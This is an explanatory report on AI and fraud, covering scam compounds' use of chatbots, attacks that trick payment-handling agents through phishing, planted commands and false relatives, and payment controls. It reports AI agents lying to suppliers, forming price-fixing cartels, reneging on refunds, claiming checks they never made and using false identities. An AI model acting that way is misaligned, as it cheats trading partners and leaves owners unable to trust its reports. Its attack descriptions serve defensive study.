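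The conditions of a study could bias the results either way. A volunteer who gives away an invented password loses nothing and may be trying to please the researchers. But participants know they are being watched, and some may suspect a trick. A click is also much easier to get than a payment, since a victim who has clicked may still leave the page or ask a relative, or the bank may block the transfer.

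Simulated victims raise further problems. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), a study in which models played both scammer and target, acknowledges that simulations may not capture people's emotional responses, relevant knowledge or actions outside the chat. Those outside actions are especially important for fraud. An accounts clerk can walk over to a colleague's desk, but Squire's simulated buyers could only keep chatting, pay or leave.

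The experiments also used volunteers who were already willing to engage. Figueiredo and colleagues' volunteers were waiting for a call, and Gressel and colleagues asked theirs to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Real scammers have to find people who will answer a stranger, and most people don't. A success rate of 46% or 52% among volunteers therefore can't be used to estimate how many people a criminal would defraud.

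### What criminals use language models for

The best first-hand evidence comes from people who have worked in scam compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups force trafficked workers to deceive victims online. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. The group comprised 115 low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 others, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the interviewees through aid organisations, survivor networks and other contacts, so the sample may not be typical of the industry.

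All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies based on the conversation so far, pasting in the victim's messages and copying the answer back. Less commonly, groups were testing AI-written greetings, shared collections of successful instructions, and systems that wrote replies to several victims at once, so that each worker could handle more.

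When AI only drafts and translates messages, a person still runs the conversation. The worker reads what the victim has written, decides whether to use the suggested reply and can take over when something goes wrong. AI helps the worker write better in the victim's language and saves time. Each worker handles dozens of conversations at once, but the group still has to house and guard a large workforce. If AI ran the scam, the group would need people only for the steps it couldn't or wouldn't automate.

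Gressel and colleagues heard reports that groups had automated the first contact, but none that AI was running the whole trust-building stage or a complete scam. They still expect the stages before the money is extracted to become fully automated, partly because of how the groups divide the work. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust, largely by following scripts. Senior specialists then took over to extract the money. Insiders said managers would trust only their most skilled people with this last stage, and Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing it.

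AI companies' reports on the misuse of their own products describe similar help with writing. In August 2025, Anthropic reported on a Telegram service with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered romance scammers replies written by Claude. That year, OpenAI described scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT for tasks such as writing and translating messages. Heiding and Lermen cite OpenAI's statement that it disrupted more than forty malicious networks, but this total includes propaganda and hacking as well as fraud. Google's January 2025 report on its model Gemini dealt mainly with government-backed groups and found that AI had made them more productive without giving them new abilities.

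The more autonomous operations in Anthropic's 2026 report were mainly intrusions into computer systems. A model that can run an intrusion could probably also run a scam conversation. It is harder to tell whether criminals have already handed such conversations over to models on a large scale. Each AI company sees only how its own products are used and chooses which cases to publish. It can't see what criminals do with models they run on their own computers, and it rarely learns whether a victim paid. The lack of well-documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that AI-run payment fraud is rare.

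### Why the cost of a conversation matters

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the compounds had not automated more because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. *Why do Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria?*, a 2012 paper by the computer scientist Cormac Herley, helps to explain when this would change. Herley argued that scammers tell implausible stories because sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply takes up their time. An absurd story discourages people who would eventually become suspicious, so the scammer can concentrate on the few who will pay.

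The argument can be put as a formula. Let *d* be the share of the people contacted who would pay, *t* the share of these payers who reply, and *f* the share of non-payers who reply. *G* is the gain from each victim and *C* the cost of each conversation. The average profit per person contacted is then

*d* · *t* · (*G* − *C*) − (1 − *d*) · *f* · *C*.

The first part is the profit from people who reply and pay. The second is the money wasted on people who reply but never pay.

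Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 1,000 would pay, that 80% of payers and 5% of non-payers reply, and that each victim loses $2,000. For every 100,000 people contacted, about 80 reply and pay, while 4,995 reply but don't pay. If each conversation costs $60 in wages, the scammer loses about $1.44 per person contacted. If it costs $1, the scammer earns about $1.55. The table shows what happens when one of the other numbers changes.

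| Assumption | Profit per contact at $60 a conversation | Profit per contact at $1 a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | −$1.44 | $1.55 |
| Only 2% of non-payers reply | $0.35 | $1.58 |
| One person in 10,000 would pay | −$2.84 | $0.11 |
| Each victim loses $100 | −$2.96 | $0.03 |

The second row illustrates Herley's explanation of why scammers tell absurd stories. When conversations are expensive, an absurd story can make them profitable if it deters enough people who would never pay without losing any who would. When conversations are cheap, this filtering makes hardly any difference to profit, so a scammer can use a more plausible story even if it attracts replies from many doubters. People may then be less able to rely on an obviously ridiculous message as a sign of fraud.

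The last two rows show that cheap conversations also make rarer victims and smaller sums worth pursuing. At $60 a conversation, the scammer needs at least one in about 520 people contacted to pay, but at $1, one in about 32,000 is enough. An AI system could therefore be much less persuasive than a person and still make money.

The formula also fits what the insiders said about trafficked workers. If forced labour brings the cost of a conversation down to $5, the scammer in the original example already earns about $1.35 per contact, and switching to AI at $1 per conversation would add only 20 cents. So the groups with the cheapest labour have the least to gain from automation, while a fraudster who works alone or has to pay ordinary wages would gain more.

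The costs in the experiments were mostly well below $1. Figueiredo and colleagues paid about $0.39 per scam call. Squire's 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 2.5 cents per simulated payment, including the buyer's side. But a marketplace chat of three or four turns is much cheaper than a romance scam, in which the model may have to process weeks of messages. The insiders' remark about cost also dates from late 2024 or 2025, and prices have changed since.

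Heiding and colleagues made a more detailed estimate for phishing. They assumed that each successful fraud brought in $136. Because they lacked data on criminals, they took the share of clicks that lead to a payment from legitimate online marketing. If that share were 2.35%, a middle value, an AI system that took 260 hours to develop would recover its cost after about 10,200 emails. At the lowest value, 0.6%, it would need about 54,000. Emails written by human experts were profitable only at the highest value, 7.9%, and only if the writer could otherwise earn no more than a low Russian wage.

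This comparison is unfair to the human writers. The estimate counts half an hour of work for every expert email, but in the experiment the experts wrote one email for their whole group of about 25. That half hour costs about 11 cents per recipient at the Russian wage. At the middle value, the experts' email would then earn about $1.61 per recipient, slightly more than the AI's $1.58 before development costs. Heiding and colleagues reply that one email would not suit a larger and more varied group. That is probably true, but then AI's advantage is in writing to many different people individually, and a person can still compete when the group is small and has similar interests.

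Herley's formula leaves out several costs that AI doesn't remove. Scammers need accounts and phone numbers to contact people, and platforms block many of these accounts and numbers. Scammers also have to pay whoever launders the money, and banks stop or reverse some payments. Developing the system costs money before the first victim pays, and a group may still use skilled people for the final stage. The formula also leaves out the risk of arrest and the possibility that people become more suspicious as such scams spread.

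Accounting for these omissions can turn the profit into a loss. Suppose that launderers take half of the $2,000 and banks block half of the payments, leaving an average gain of $500. At $1 a conversation, the scammer still earns about 35 cents per person contacted. But if replacing blocked accounts and phone numbers costs 40 cents per contact, the scam loses money even at that low price per conversation. As conversations become cheaper, the profit from a scam depends more on the cost of reaching people and collecting their money.

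## AI agents with access to money: tricked by others, or deceiving unprompted

In the frauds described so far, a person sent the money or released the goods. AI agents are beginning to take over this step. Visa and Mastercard have programmes meant to let agents pay on a user's behalf, according to *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026). To get such a payment, a fraudster needs to deceive only the agent. An agent with access to money could also mislead someone without a criminal directing it. Many experiments show that agents can be tricked, while the evidence that they mislead people unprompted comes mostly from simulated businesses.

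### How a stranger's message becomes a valid payment

A bank checks whether a payment instruction comes from an authorised customer, and an agent that holds a company's payment credentials passes this check. The bank can't see when a stranger's email prompted the payment. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Advice from another party can't extend what an agent is allowed to do, but a model may act as though it did.

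Employees can be deceived in much the same way, as the Arup transfers showed. But a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as a single sequence of text. Developers label each part and train models to give the owner's instructions priority. This training makes a model likely to follow the owner but doesn't guarantee it, whereas a database's access rules apply every time. Copies of the same agent also tend to respond alike, so a message that deceives one company's agent may deceive many others.

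Prompt injection puts a command where none belongs, such as in an invoice, so a filter can look for it. Ordinary persuasion gives the agent a reason to act, such as a relative's emergency or an order from a director. This is harder to filter because a false reason can have the same wording as a true one. Ignoring everything it read in emails would protect the agent but make it useless.

### A supplier's new bank details

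Suppose a company's agent reads invoices in the accounts mailbox and pays those that match an order. After a supplier delivers £48,000 worth of parts, a fraudster with access to the supplier's mailbox replies in the existing conversation, attaches the real invoice and says that the supplier has changed banks. The agent confirms that the price and quantity match the order and that the parts have arrived. Only the account number differs. The agent updates the supplier's record and pays, and the bank receives a correct instruction from an authorised customer.

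In a version with prompt injection, the attachment would also contain an instruction to the software to replace the account number without raising a query. A defence that removes commands from documents could stop that attack. It would not stop the first attack, which contains no command, only a false statement of a kind that suppliers often make truthfully.

To discover the fraud, the agent has to check the new details with someone the fraudster doesn't control. A reply to the email would go to the fraudster, just as an email to the carrier's genuine address would have gone to the thieves in the crab case.

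### Lures that look like the next step

In January 2026, *When Bots Take the Bait* reported tests of five freely available programs that let a language model operate a web browser. All five used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers built 500 tasks involving shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email, and put a lure into each page. A customer survey, for example, might offer entry into a prize draw in return for a bank card number.

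On average, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 67.5% of tasks. They were most likely to grant an unnecessary permission, such as access to a camera (80.9%), and least likely to give away sensitive data such as card numbers (56.4%). When the researchers added lures to copies of 26 real websites, the attack success rate fell by about 12%, mostly because the agents struggled to operate the more complicated pages.

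Lures that seemed to be part of the task worked 76.0% of the time, about as often as those that imitated a trusted organisation (75.8%) and more often than urgent ones (62.6%). In a separate test, agents registering for a course encountered an extra, harmful step at the end of the form. They completed it 78.4% of the time when the page presented it as necessary to finish registering, 55% when the page gave no reason for it, and 48.4% when the page presented it as part of a different course.

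*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, October 2026) tested newer models on email. Each agent received one email at a time and chose an action, such as reporting the message, clicking a link, providing information or drafting a reply. Six agents first handled phishing emails from public collections. They caught every one and complied with none.

The researchers then used one AI model to write new phishing emails and another to revise the writing instructions based on how the target agent responded. The revisions made a large difference to four of the six agents. Qwen3.7-Plus's combined failure score, where higher is worse, rose from 0.12 with the unrevised instructions to 0.95 with the revised ones. The scores for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed.

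Tan and colleagues also wrote a general set of instructions and tested it on nine further agents. Four caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. Most of the other five were much more resistant. A good result on old phishing emails is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist new ones, and resistance depends heavily on the choice of model.

Among 180 phishing emails, agents were more likely to miss those that presented a request as the continuation of existing work, and less likely to miss those that stressed urgency or authority. These correlations are weak, but a small follow-up experiment was consistent with them. When the researchers replaced the appeal to existing work with authority and urgency, both agents they tested caught every email.

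The two studies differ on whether claims of authority help an attack. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, removing words such as "government" and "bank" from the pages made the attacks about 14% less successful, so false authority seems to have helped the attacker. The results may differ because the newer models in *AgentPhishing* have learned to discount such claims, or because agents treat a web page differently from an email. Both studies found that a request is persuasive when it looks like the next step in the task. The supplier's email with new bank details fits this description, since it is about a real invoice and contains no unusual demand.

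*AgentPhishing* gives only rough estimates for each agent. Many of its percentages are multiples of one twelfth, which implies about a dozen phishing emails per condition. The agents could not make payments, and the researchers scored the chosen action without carrying it out. An agent that merely ignored or archived a phishing email counted as having detected it.

### Requests for money from false relatives and colleagues

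He and colleagues tested payments directly, in a simulation with more than 30 applications for banking, messaging, shopping and other everyday activities. In each of 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, GPT-5.4 played a fraudster who posed as someone the agent's owner knew. The requests usually started small. Posing as the owner's mother, it might ask for $50 for parking and food at a hospital, then for larger sums as the supposed emergency grew worse.

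The tasks had four levels of difficulty. At the first two, the fraudster knew little about the owner, and the agent could call relatives who would truthfully deny the story. At the third, the fraudster had details such as medical records, and nobody answered the agent's calls. At the fourth, accomplices answered and confirmed the story.

An attack counted as successful if the agent made any unauthorised transfer or gave away sensitive information. In Chinese, success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small model. The English tests, which did not include GPT-6, had success rates from 38.8% to 94.4%. Attacks in workplace scenarios had the lowest success rate of any scenario type in Chinese, 31.7%, but succeeded 65.0% of the time in English. A company can't assume that an agent tested in one language will be equally safe in another.

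A $50 payment and an emptied account count equally in these rates. Average losses differ more between models, at ¥67 per task for GPT-6 and ¥3,536 for Qwen3-8B. The study also has no human comparison. A person who couldn't reach anyone, or whose father and sister both seemed to confirm an emergency, might pay too.

The agents' failure to check is harder to excuse because their standard instructions told them to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel. In the Chinese tasks, the 11 models checked on average only about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. Some falsely claimed to have taken precautions, such as calling the police. Across 160 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 claims of actions it had not carried out. An owner who relied on the agent's account would think it had been much more careful than it was.

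Checking a story did not help when the fraudster controlled the answers. In one English conversation, DeepSeek-V4 contacted all five people or services available to verify the story, but accomplices had taken over all of them, and the agent sent $6,550 in six payments.

The researchers then repeated the tasks with prompt injection added to the conversation. In Chinese, this made eight of the 11 models more vulnerable. The success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1% to 68.8%. For Opus 4.6 it fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, perhaps because the obvious commands led it to treat the whole conversation as suspicious. A model can evidently resist false stories well and planted commands badly, or the reverse, so buyers need to test both.

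### What defences cost in ordinary work

An agent that refuses every payment is safe from fraud but can't pay bills, so He and colleagues also gave each agent 40 genuine requests in each language, from real contacts who would confirm them if asked. The table shows the Chinese results for two defences: adding five safety rules to the agent's instructions, and training the small Qwen3-8B model on simulated attacks and honest requests.

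| Agent | Successful attacks | Successful attacks with prompt injection | Genuine requests completed | Completed after an independent check | Genuine requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety rules | 0.6% | 45.0% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 100% | 10.0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with safety rules | 36.9% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
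| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 38.8% | 51.3% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 5.0% |

With the safety rules, GPT-5.4 resisted nearly every ordinary attack, but it also refused 22 of the 40 genuine requests, so few owners would keep such an agent. Its resistance also varied with the type of attack and the language. In Chinese, 45% of attacks with prompt injection still succeeded, and in English, 16.3% of ordinary attacks did.

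GLM-5 reached a better compromise with the rules. It completed 36 of the 40 genuine requests and checked 33 of them first, compared with four without the rules, but more than a third of attacks still succeeded. The trained Qwen3-8B had similar results, which shows that a small model can learn to check. GPT-5.4 played the fraudster in both the training and the test, so a different attacker might do better against the trained model.

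*When Bots Take the Bait* tested a defence called Supervisor, which runs outside the agent and checks each action before the browser carries it out. It uses a language model to compare the page with the facts the user has supplied, and the action with what the task requires. Supervisor reduced the success rate of attacks by 78.1% on average. With it, agents took 7.7% longer and completed 79.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 81.7% without it.

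A rival program, AGrail, cut successful attacks by 63.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks fell to 72.4%. Adding safety advice to the agents' instructions barely affected completion of ordinary tasks, which was 81.4%, but gave the weakest protection.

The comparison probably favours Supervisor, because the researchers defined their attacks as conflicts between the page and either the known facts or the user's goal, and Supervisor checks for exactly these conflicts. In the invoice example, it could detect that the new account number differs from the one on file and flag the payment for a check. But it would also flag a payment to a supplier that really had changed banks, because it can't determine from the email whether the supplier is honest.

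### False reports that pass from one agent to another

Companies may divide a job among several agents. One might approve suppliers, another prepare payments and a third release them. If a fraudster deceives the first, the others can receive the false information from an agent they have reason to trust, without seeing the original message.

Boots studied how false information spreads between AI agents. Twelve agents, all using the small model Qwen3-4B, researched, verified and published short briefs about fictional events and supplies. One source sent misleading reports to a single researcher agent. In 30 simulated networks, 40% of the other agents later treated an unsupported claim as verified or requested an action nobody had approved. The figure was the same whether or not agents could publish their reports, perhaps because they could also pass information privately.

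In a separate test, agents accepted a false claim 75.0% of the time when one publisher had issued all the reports, and 78.3% of the time when several publishers repeated the same source. The difference is too small to show that apparent agreement among publishers made agents more likely to accept the claim.

Corrections worked better when they listed the later reports that relied on the false one. Every agent received a notice in both versions of the experiment. When the notice identified only the original source, 14.4% of decisions remained invalid, compared with 8.1% when it also listed the dependent reports. The corrections did not reduce performance on honest material. This suggests that a company that discovers a false account number in its payment system should also trace every record and scheduled payment that uses it.

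The corrections did not stop agents from requesting unapproved actions. After every version, all 90 decisions by the coordinating agents still included such a request. A separate program that held the list of permissions blocked every request, and would have done so however persuasive the false report was, because it did not use the model's assessment.

This result shows the value of keeping permissions outside the model, but it reveals little about how much deception contributed to the requests, because these small agents often made mistakes without being misled. Only 38 of 70 preliminary runs without any misleading material met the study's full standard for safe work. Newer and larger models might make fewer mistakes.

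### Telling deception from error and role-play

An agent that handles money can also give false information to people who haven't tried to deceive it. It may make an error because it has lost track of what it did. It may be role-playing, treating the situation as a game in which bluffing is allowed. Or it may have the correct information and say something false because this helps it reach its goal. Only the last would be social engineering by the agent, although an error can cost the other person just as much money.

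An agent's words alone rarely show whether it was tricked or was deceiving someone unprompted. Useful evidence includes whether the agent could state the truth when asked, whether it said in its reasoning that it meant to mislead, and whether its false statements consistently worked in its favour, since errors should sometimes lose it money.

The refund scenario in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* shows how hard it is to create pressure without hinting at a lie. The agent reads in a private note that a cash refund will count against its record and that it must avoid one "by any means available". The note doesn't mention deception, but a model could reasonably read it as permission to deceive. The comparison note contains an instruction to resolve the request accurately and according to policy. A false answer under the first note would therefore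 be unprompted only in the narrow sense that nobody had explicitly asked for it.

The same question arises with a well-known case from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested what the model could do in the outside world. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

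This was a false statement to a real person, and it served the model's goal. But the model was much less independent than in many retellings, because researchers had suggested the site and carried out the model's actions in the browser. The case also involved no theft. It shows that a model could tell a useful lie when a task called for one, but not that it would have found and hired the worker by itself.

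### Lies in simulated businesses

The largest body of evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a set of business simulations by the evaluation company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of which try to exploit it. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several businesses compete.

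In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made more money than earlier models, partly by misleading others. Inc. reports that the model lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. In one case, it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it.

Later models behaved similarly. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also invented rival quotes and broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

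Other AI companies' models also did this. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price, then immediately undercut them.

An invented quote is the clearest example of deception in these simulations. It gives the supplier a false reason to charge less, and it always favours the agent that invents it. Human buyers also bluff about competing offers, so a model could have learned this from accounts of ordinary negotiation. Even so, a company whose agent misleads its suppliers could lose their trust or face legal claims.

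A sceptic can object that the models were playing a game. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model's instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, and that it realised it was in a simulation. Nobody lost real money, and many people who would never cheat a customer will bluff in a board game. We therefore can't infer from these results how often the same model would mislead a real supplier.

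The objection is weaker as a reason to trust the agent with real money. The owner of a real business might also tell the agent to maximise profit, and the agent would have to recognise that the customers were real. A model that mistook the business for another test could cause the same harm as one that behaved identically whether or not the customers were real.

Behaviour also varied between versions from the same company. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, but the model sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high. Futurism reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had earlier also trusted suppliers too much, once paying before it had received an order specification.

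Opus 4.8 was both honest and gullible, but the two traits may have unrelated causes. A test should still measure both, because a company that chose an agent only for never lying in simulations could end up with one that pays fake suppliers.

### How much of the false information is deliberate

Examples chosen by testers can't show how common deception is. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined all 2,583 emails that agents sent one another in 20 Arena simulations. The 13 models involved had instructions to run the business profitably but none about honesty. An AI judge read each email, and a separate program checked factual claims against the simulation's records.

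An AI judge classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. Two other AI judges gave similar figures, 11.5% and 10.4%. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and about 21% involved collusion.

Many of the false claims would matter in a payment dispute. Of the false claims the researchers examined, 137 were about payments, and the agents could have checked each one against the bank ledger. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read the ledger within the simulated day before it made the claim. This looks suspicious, but the agent may have misread the ledger or failed to use what it had read.

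The agents' reasoning provides little evidence of intent. The main judge had reasoning for 218 misaligned emails and found clear intent in 33, mostly cases of collusion. It found no clear intent in the 131 emails with false factual claims, while the two other judges found it in four of 127 such emails and five of 105. But 69 emails that had seemed harmless came with reasoning that showed the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. The judges saw only summaries of the reasoning, which could have left out evidence of other cases.

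These figures suggest that much of the 12.6% may reflect poor record-keeping rather than lying. Even without deception, trading partners would have had trouble relying on the agents, because when an otherwise unobjectionable email promised a transfer of money or goods, the agent kept the promise only 31.5% of the time. In misaligned emails, the agent kept such promises 56.9% of the time, so these emails were not mainly empty promises.

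The odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were about 65% higher if the recipient had recently sent it one. Low stock raised the odds by 58%, although this result was weaker with the other judges. Falling revenue had no clear effect, and more capable models were not consistently worse. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation of firms in a coffee supply chain, also found that misconduct depends partly on the trading partner. Testing an agent only with honest partners could therefore miss behaviour that appears once another agent starts cheating.

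### Shops and inboxes outside the simulation

In trials with real goods, AI agents have shown more confusion than deliberate deception. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. For a time, the model told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Its message had the same form as the fraudulent bank details in the invoice example, but the invented account could not benefit the model or anyone else, so error is the obvious explanation. The model also claimed to have visited an address in person and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods.

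By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Later that year, *Wall Street Journal* journalists tried a similar machine in their newsroom and talked the agent into giving away stock. Anthropic then added a second agent as a supervising chief executive, but one journalist forged board documents that suspended the supervisor's authority, and both agents accepted them. The journalists had permission to try to break the system, so this wasn't a crime, but the goods were real and the machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

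The emails sent by agents in the AI Village are a more difficult case. This public project gives agents computers, email accounts and shared goals. On Christmas Day 2025, an agent whose goal was to perform acts of kindness sent an unsolicited thank-you message to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go. Pike was furious. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the agent's steps from the project's published records. The message said that an AI system had written it, so it was not deceptive about its sender.

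Other emails from the project came closer to deception. In autumn 2025, the project's organisers reported that its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and that most contained errors, inventions or possibly lies. The false claims tended to make the agents' projects sound more successful, so the agents may have been exaggerating to get attention. But they had also made up many of the email addresses, which defeats the purpose of a persuasive email, so careless invention explains both the false claims and the false addresses.

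The most serious case in 2026 involving an outside person occurred in AISI's cybersecurity test, when an agent used false identities to press a software maintainer for approval. The agent could not plausibly have created several identities to support the same request by mistake. But it may have been role-playing, unaware that the maintainer was a real person.

### Whether an AI system has started a theft

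None of these cases is a confirmed theft of real money or goods by an AI system acting unprompted. The refunds and lower prices in Vending-Bench came from simulated customers and suppliers, and the false payment details in Anthropic's shop were almost certainly a mistake. In the newsroom, people took goods from the agent. In the scams described in the previous section, a person gave the orders.

Such a theft may still have happened. To confirm one, investigators would need to show that someone lost property because of a false statement by the agent, that the agent had the correct information, and that neither its owner nor an outsider had told it to deceive. Most of this evidence is in private company records. A customer whose refund never arrives will probably complain about poor service, and the company may call it a software fault, so small losses could go unrecognised for a long time.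 A loss of millions would be harder to miss, because the victim, an insurer or the police would have good reason to ask for the agent's records.

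## Checks that do not depend on recognising a fake

A company's checks can stop a fraudulent payment without anyone working out whether a voice is synthetic, as the failed attempts at Ferrari and the New York investment firm showed. But they can fail if the fraudster controls the answer or staff skip them.

### What each payment control stops

In a call-back check, the employee confirms a request through contact details already on file. If a caller who sounds like the finance director asks for an urgent transfer, the clerk hangs up and dials the director's number in the company directory. This works even against a perfect voice clone, because the clerk's call reaches the real director. The check fails if a fraudster has already changed the number on file, so a new phone number deserves as much suspicion as a new bank account.

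*AI-Powered Fraud*, advice to companies from the law firm Taft, describes a strict check for changes to a supplier's bank details. The company phones two named representatives of the supplier separately, on numbers agreed in advance. A manager then approves the change, which takes effect after at least 48 hours.

Requiring two people to approve a payment protects against a fraud that deceives only one of them. At Arup, where one employee made 15 transfers, a second approver would have had 15 chances to object. But the second person has to look at the evidence, because if they only ask the first employee whether the payment is genuine, that employee will repeat what the fraudster said.

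A delay before the first payment to a new account gives the company time to make these checks and the real supplier or executive time to notice something odd, though it achieves little if nobody uses that time. Banks can also delay payments. Grant Thornton's *Balancing risk and trust* mentions British legislation that now gives banks up to four business days, instead of one, to process outgoing payments they suspect of fraud.

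With name matching, the bank compares the payee name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. This can expose a fraudster who poses as a known supplier but uses an account in another name. It is much less useful against the confidential deals in the Manhattan indictment. An employee paying an unfamiliar company for the first time doesn't know what name to expect, so the fraudsters can provide the name on their account.

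### Why the second check must be independent

If two independent checks each miss one fraud in five, one fraud in 25 gets past both. Of 1,000 attempted frauds, the first check misses 200, and the second misses 40 of those.

If the fraudster supplies the contact for the second check, the person who answers will confirm the story. The second check then catches almost none of the 200, and the chance of missing a fraud stays near one in five.

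Many real checks fall between these extremes. Let *m* be the share of frauds that each check misses when it works properly, and *c* the share of second checks that are worthless because the fraudster controls them. The chance that a fraud passes both is

*m* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*).

| Share of second checks that are worthless | Frauds that pass both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 10% | 56 |
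| 50% | 120 |
| All | 200 |

The same formula applies when a second approver signs without reading. An approver who does this half the time lets through three times as many frauds as one who always reads the request.

The false lawyer in the Manhattan indictment belongs in the last row because, according to ABC News, the supposed chief executive told the employee whom to contact. Such a check may be worse than no second check, because someone who has already "checked" with a lawyer has less reason to ask anybody else.

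An independent check would have been to look up the law firm's main number and ask for the lawyer by name, or to call the chief executive through the company directory. A company can prepare for demands for secrecy by telling staff that no confidential deal is exempt from its payment checks and that no real executive will punish them for calling back.

The one-in-five figure is only an illustration, and checks by people in the same company are rarely fully independent. For example, two approvers may both be afraid of annoying the chief executive. The operations department in New York had an advantage because the fraudsters had not spent days winning its trust.

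### Checking pickups and changed destinations

Lacey (2026) advises freight brokers in *Grand Theft Cargo* to call the carrier on the number in the federal register, even if everything seems in order. Thieves sometimes give a number that differs from the real one by a single digit. In the snow crab theft, a call to the carrier's main number exposed the fraud, but only after the crab was gone.

However, thieves sometimes change carriers' contact details in the register, so a broker is safer using a number it has used on earlier jobs. If it has never worked with the carrier, a recent change in the register is a reason to wait and look for another source.

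Lacey also recommends that whoever loads the truck photograph the driver's licence and the truck's placard, which shows the carrier's name and registration number, before releasing the goods. The broker then compares the pictures with the information from the carrier. In the crab theft, a picture taken at the warehouse would have exposed the mismatch that the conspirator's emailed pictures hid. But a match proves little if the thief also supplied the information the broker is checking against, such as the driver's name.

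Changed destinations need a similar check. A driver hired by thieves posing as a broker may have only the thieves' phone number and an altered bill of lading, so calling that number to confirm a new address will not help. Warehouse staff can tell the driver where the load is going, compare this with the driver's papers, and provide a number for the shipper. If a new address arrives later, the driver can then check it with the shipper, using a number that did not come from the thieves.

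### Evidence from name matching in Britain

British banks began introducing name matching, which they call Confirmation of Payee, in 2019. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that it covers more than 99% of the firms that use Faster Payments, the country's system for near-instant transfers. The operator, Pay.UK, reports in *Confirmation of Payee* that the rate of claims to recover misdirected payments fell by 53%. Many such payments are ordinary mistakes, such as a mistyped account number, so this figure does not measure how much fraud was prevented.

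UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) offers some indirect support for name matching. Losses from redirected invoices and regular payments fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, and cases fell by about half. Over the same period, losses from investment scams doubled to £221.5 million. Name matching seldom helps against investment scams, because the victim intends to pay the account's owner.

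One would expect this pattern if name matching worked. But banks also added warnings and improved their monitoring during those years, and nobody has compared similar customers with and without the name check. Banks in the euro area have had to offer an equivalent check since October 2025.

### Recalling a payment

A victim who discovers a fraud quickly may still get the money back. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells victims to ask their own bank for a recall immediately and to file a complaint that includes the banking details. If the case meets the criteria, an FBI team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. The team can also trace the money to a second account. The table is based on the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), with losses for international cases calculated by subtraction.

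| Cases in 2025 | Incidents | Reported losses | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

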